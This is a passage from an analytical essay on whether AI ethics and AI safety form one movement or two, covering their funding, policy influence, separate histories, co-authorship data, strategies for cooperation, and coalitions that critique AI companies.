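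Silva and Oduro's case is stronger on what each field treats as its own problem. Several papers found that alignment training and toxic-language filters harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These are safety measures, yet the papers describing the damage presented it as an ethics problem. Only eight safety papers mentioned race at all, and none named Black communities. A harm can go unexamined even as the number of ethics papers rises, because the people who build the safeguards aren't the ones who study their side effects.

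### Money

Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest donor. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety, security and related training of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though many of the figures are guesses and some money is counted twice.

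Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for AI ethics. The grants Grunewald collected are far smaller but were also growing. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $210,000 in 2019 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the extinction statement. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a much larger programme that ten foundations announced in October 2025. They promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026, and some of it will go to work outside AI ethics.

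The gap in money is therefore large and probably widening. But none of the ten foundations appears in Manifund's list of safety funders. Safety has grown mainly by attracting its own donors, many of whom care about catastrophic risk itself and might not otherwise have funded work on discrimination. There is no documented case of one of these funders cutting its ethics grants to pay for safety, which would be clear evidence of displacement. Safety groups can still use their extra money for fellowships, policy staff and access to officials, so ethics groups could lose influence even if they keep their grants.

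### Law and company policy

Early policy evidence mostly went against the distraction argument. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after months of publicity about extinction and still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit that November supported the argument more, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. Grunewald accepts that a global summit has reason to focus on global dangers, but he still counts the summit as some evidence of crowding out.

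Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is weaker now, because California and New York both adopted laws on the most advanced models in 2025. Silva and Oduro cite those laws as part of a shift towards catastrophic risk. Still, the laws don't show that legislators gave up legislation on present harms.

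*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. The most common risk in them was weak security in AI systems. Privacy came up in 184 documents, dangerous capabilities in 123, unfair discrimination in 87, and AI pursuing its own goals in 38. Environmental harm also came up in 38, but only two of those set out detailed measures against it. This pattern doesn't match either side's priorities very well. The count leaves out state laws and general laws against discrimination. It also combines six years into one total, so it can't show whether attention to any harm fell as warnings about extinction spread, and no study seems to have traced that.

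Company policy is more lopsided. Developers of the most advanced models publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add once a model crosses a threshold. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a model could treat Black applicants for housing or jobs worse without triggering the framework's safeguards. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

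A company may deal with discrimination outside its framework. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. But Google was responding to public embarrassment, while a framework commits a company to act beforehand. Silva and Oduro also argue that the frameworks influence which tests researchers build and which work gets funded. If so, leaving out discrimination would matter beyond the companies themselves.

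The clearest example of present harms losing priority is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination from the list of risks that companies had to assess to an optional list. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* notes that this left four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The final version partly reversed this change. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they list possible dangers, but the code still singles out the same four risks for particular attention.

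CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the change to a narrow reading of the EU's AI Act, under which a risk counts as systemic only if a model's most advanced capabilities cause it. Discrimination fits that test badly because even a fairly ordinary model can discriminate. This legal explanation leaves open whether warnings about extinction made the drafters more inclined to read the law that way.

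## Are they two factions of one movement?

The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety is a frame dispute only if the two belong to the same movement. If they never formed a single movement, it is closer to a framing contest between rivals. Members of one movement need each other's support, so they have a reason to seek consensus, while rivals can compete indefinitely for the attention of the same officials and journalists.

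### Separate histories

In July 2023, after journalists asked her about a "schism" between the two communities, the linguist Emily Bender objected to the word in a post titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. She argued that "schism" implies the two were once a single group, and that they never were.

The history mostly supports her. Roytburg and Miller, who use the word "schism" themselves, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligence as an existential risk. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into problems engineers could work on. Effective altruism, whose followers try to do the most good with their money and careers, strongly influenced what the field worked on. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and its two main conferences began in 2018. Neither community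 broke away from the other, so Kretschmer's definition of a schism, the formal severing of a relationship, doesn't fit.

The two sides may not agree on what they are arguing about. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, either existing or near at hand. Everyone in the Austin movement agreed that nuclear weapons existed and were dangerous, but Bender and someone who expects superintelligence have no comparable starting point.

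Still, groups with different histories can join a movement later, and the disarmament movement was a collection of very different groups. Bristow and colleagues also question how distinct the two sides are, describing ethics and safety as overlapping communities and the division as a false binary. Someone can expect very powerful AI within a few years and blame corporate greed for the danger, or doubt that superintelligence is possible and still want strict limits on the largest models. Several prominent moral philosophers who work on AI are longtermists, so the label "ethics" fits both them and their critics. Reserving the label "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased policing system poses no safety problem for the people it targets.

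Bristow and colleagues worry that talk of two camps will encourage people to behave like two camps, and they suggest ways individuals can avoid this. Their argument is convincing about opinions but applies less to social ties, because people with a wide range of opinions can still work, publish and raise money in two separate groups.

### Should AI safety stop at catastrophe?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for removing the boundary between AI ethics and AI safety. On their definition, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many safety researchers would agree if asked. But in practice the field often operates as if its subject were future catastrophes, which makes work on bias, misinformation and privacy seem marginal.

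Their first argument is that "catastrophe" poorly describes what safety researchers study. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and a method for finding out what happens inside a model is useful whatever harm the model might do. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training data contained both. Some of the catastrophes that safety researchers describe, such as AI permanently undermining democracy, are larger versions of harms that other researchers already study.

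The second argument is practical. Suppose two papers report similar experiments on a current model, and only one presents them as a step towards controlling superintelligence. If AI safety means preventing catastrophe, only that paper counts as safety research, although both contribute the same knowledge. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders and officials to judge research by how much harm it is likely to prevent. They answer the worry that catastrophic risk would then get less attention by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if work on it prevents the most harm.

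That answer doesn't settle the original disagreement, because people disagree about how much harm such work prevents. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophe has no more merit than other work, but someone who thinks extinction is likely would expect it to have more.

Their definition also leaves out part of AI ethics. They accept that research on power and legitimacy is hard to describe as harm reduction, and that accountability is primarily about justice for people AI has already harmed. A field built on their definition could easily include a researcher who measures bias in hiring software, but it would have less room for one who asks what gives an employer the right to use the software at all. That question is closer to what many ethics researchers think is wrong.

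Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the field they would like to have. They recommend shared conferences and journals, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, which would be unnecessary advice if the two were already one field.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between safety and ethics research. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 of these 6,442 papers (9.5%) contained keywords from both the safety and ethics lists. The rest were divided almost evenly between the two subjects.

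They then mapped the co-authorships of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of the papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field, compared with the roughly half expected if two groups of about this size chose co-authors at random. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% stayed within safety, and for ethics the figure was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher because a collaboration between the two fields lowers both fields' percentages but counts only once in the total.

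The 83% probably overstates the separation, because the method itself produces some of it. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so when two people write a safety paper together, both move towards the safety label, whatever they worked on before. A person with only safety papers can never have a co-author with only ethics papers, since their joint paper would have to be both purely safety and purely ethics. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling removes this effect from the comparison networks and leaves it in the real data. They also counted 51% of the 4,564 authors as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that most collaborations join people focused exclusively on one field.

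Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few brokers. But when the labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%, so almost any way of dividing these researchers would make the same people look essential. The real and shuffled networks differed somewhat more in distance. In the real network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five steps or fewer, against 21.5% in the shuffled networks, though the labelling problem affects this comparison too.

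The co-authorship data suggest two clusters that overlap considerably. The separation is greater than purely individual differences of opinion would produce, but "schism" overstates it.

The subjects of the papers overlap more clearly. In their 3,550 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven shared concerns:

- models that nobody can explain
- badly specified systems
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
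- poor information about training data
- systems that meet different data after release from the data they learned from
- malicious use

The two fields often want different things from the same research. Ethics researchers want explanations that help people hold a system accountable after it fails, while safety researchers want explanations that keep it from failing. Both use autoencoders, a type of neural network that can pick out patterns inside another model. Ethics researchers use them to look for bias, and safety researchers to look for concepts that people can interpret.

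Safety papers have also become more like ethics papers over the years, but ethics papers have not moved towards safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this by comparing papers in each field with the average paper in the other, using a model that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike, although that would not obviously explain why only one field moved.

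They list other limitations. A single author sorted the papers into types of risk and remedy, based on titles and abstracts. They left out blog posts, where safety researchers make much of their case. They also assigned every paper to one field or the other and excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research. So they assume the binary that Bristow and colleagues reject, and they leave out some of the work most likely to blur it.

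The two fields can converge on the same topics while their researchers still publish separately. After ChatGPT came out, both fields had the same chatbots to test and the same users trying to get round the safeguards, but researchers tend to find co-authors in their own laboratories, doctoral programmes and conferences. Two people can study the same weakness for years without meeting, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that one field may end up rediscovering what the other already knew. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists partly to prevent this, yet Roytburg and Miller note that even its call for papers tends to put the subjects in separate tracks. Their 83% figure pools six years of papers, so it can't show whether the separation is shrinking.

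Shared topics are weak evidence of a shared movement in any case. Peace activists and arms manufacturers both knew a lot about missiles.

### Bridging or confrontation?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of handling the tension:

| Mode | What people do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Hardens the division and drives away newcomers |
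| Disengagement | Avoid the disagreement and stick to their own work | Leaves caricatures unchallenged |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share conferences or projects but divide up the subjects | Problems that involve both fields go unsolved |
| Critical bridging | State the disagreements and cooperate where possible | May dilute demands that should not be compromised |

They favour critical bridging, and specifically bridging problems. They don't try to merge the communities or reconcile their philosophies, which they say would need sociological and anthropological research.

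Their case is strongest where one field's solution causes the other field's problem. For example, Silva and Oduro present evidence that safety filters harm speakers of African American English. If one team builds the filter and another studies discrimination, the second may document the harm without changing the filter. Roytburg and Miller propose a test that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and treated social groups fairly. Engineers would then have to deal with any conflict between the two aims before release. People with very different views about extinction could agree on such a test.

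No benchmark can settle the larger disagreements, such as whether a company should build a more powerful model, or whether a regulator with a small staff should start with discrimination or loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh show that shared problems exist, as their proposal requires, but they don't compare the results of joint work with those of separate or adversarial work.

Cooperation may also happen on the stronger side's terms. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson considered the technical safety agenda inadequate and pointed out that big AI companies were promoting their investment in it while cutting the teams that worked on harm from current systems. An ethics researcher who joined a technical safety project at such a company might improve the project but also make the cuts look less serious.

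Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept some of this. They say confrontation can reveal hidden assumptions about whose evidence counts, and that they may have underestimated its value where compromise would give companies cover. The European code of practice may be an example. Critics objected publicly when a draft moved discrimination to an optional list, and the final version partly restored protection for fundamental rights. The timing doesn't prove the criticism worked, but joint research on jailbreaks would not have addressed the problem.

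Those critics were confronting the people who wrote the code. Attacking another group of researchers is riskier because a third party may benefit. Carnegie Council warns that when people who should be natural allies are "at each other's throats", vested interests can more easily dismiss ethical concerns. The warning seems a better argument against personal attacks and guilt by association than against open disagreement. A researcher can work with the other side on a filter and still publicly disagree with them about a law.

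### Does the main division now run elsewhere?

People outside the two communities may not see this quarrel as the main one. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million tweets, and held 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They identified three main debates: whether to build AI from expert rules or let it learn from data at large scale, whether it is a tool or something more like a coworker, and whether to slow it down or speed it up.

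In that third debate, concerns from both communities were on the same side. People who favoured caution talked about racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large technology companies, and the wider public discussion of risk also included AI taking over. People on the other side emphasised the benefits of innovation or thought ethical questions lay outside their job. One participant said he already had his "ethics covered", and another stopped listening whenever he heard words like "catastrophic".

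This exploratory study says that its sample is not representative. Participants were recruited through LinkedIn events, and many were managers, data scientists or software engineers. These recruits may not have followed an argument between two groups of specialists. The texts also end in 2024. But the specialists are trying to persuade people much like these, who seem to hear mostly a choice between caution and speed.

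Anthis and colleagues also suggest that a warning can lose its call for regulation as it spreads. An investor may hear "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" as just "superintelligence is coming". Warnings can therefore help to speed up AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has credited Yudkowsky, who wants to halt that development, with a critical role in the decision to start the company.

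Those who want to slow AI down and those speeding it up are not clearly separate groups either. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and more than 1,000 other AI workers backed calls for an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. A former employee quoted in the same article describes Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first".

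In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, an unusual alliance criticized the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build AI that can improve itself, after the company itself warned that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also says Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to attract investors. The same sentence of the statement mentions both concentrated power, a familiar ethics concern, and loss of control, a safety concern.

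The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had joined the signatories. Max Tegmark also signed, as did Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. At least one prominent figure from AI ethics signed too, Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's work on the ethics of machine learning. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) also lists Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerating AI, under his online name, "Beff Jezos".

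Soares and Verdon want nearly opposite things, so the statement's signatories don't share a remedy, and the statement doesn't propose one. It resembles the minimal consensus that the disarmament groups looked for, except that these signatories agree only on what they oppose. Chowdhury's signature shows that the alliance was open to people from AI ethics, but not how many of them support it.

Some ethics researchers had reached a similar view of Anthropic for different reasons. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Company Anthropic Amends Core Safety Principle Amid Growing Competition in Sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, objects that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems. She thinks the company is now dropping its "veneer of safety". Someone who fears catastrophe might instead complain that Anthropic has not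 taken it seriously enough, so the two critics could sign the same letter and still disagree about what Anthropic should do next.

On this evidence, AI ethics and AI safety look more like two movements with overlapping members than like factions of one. They began separately, still mostly have their own conferences and funders, and many of their leading figures don't agree on how to describe the problem. They sometimes join the same coalition, which may be much larger than both. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, include the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI from the safety side, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on rights and accountability. They also include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.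 If these groups keep working together, they could become a movement in Benford's sense, though its members would disagree about much more than extinction and bias.
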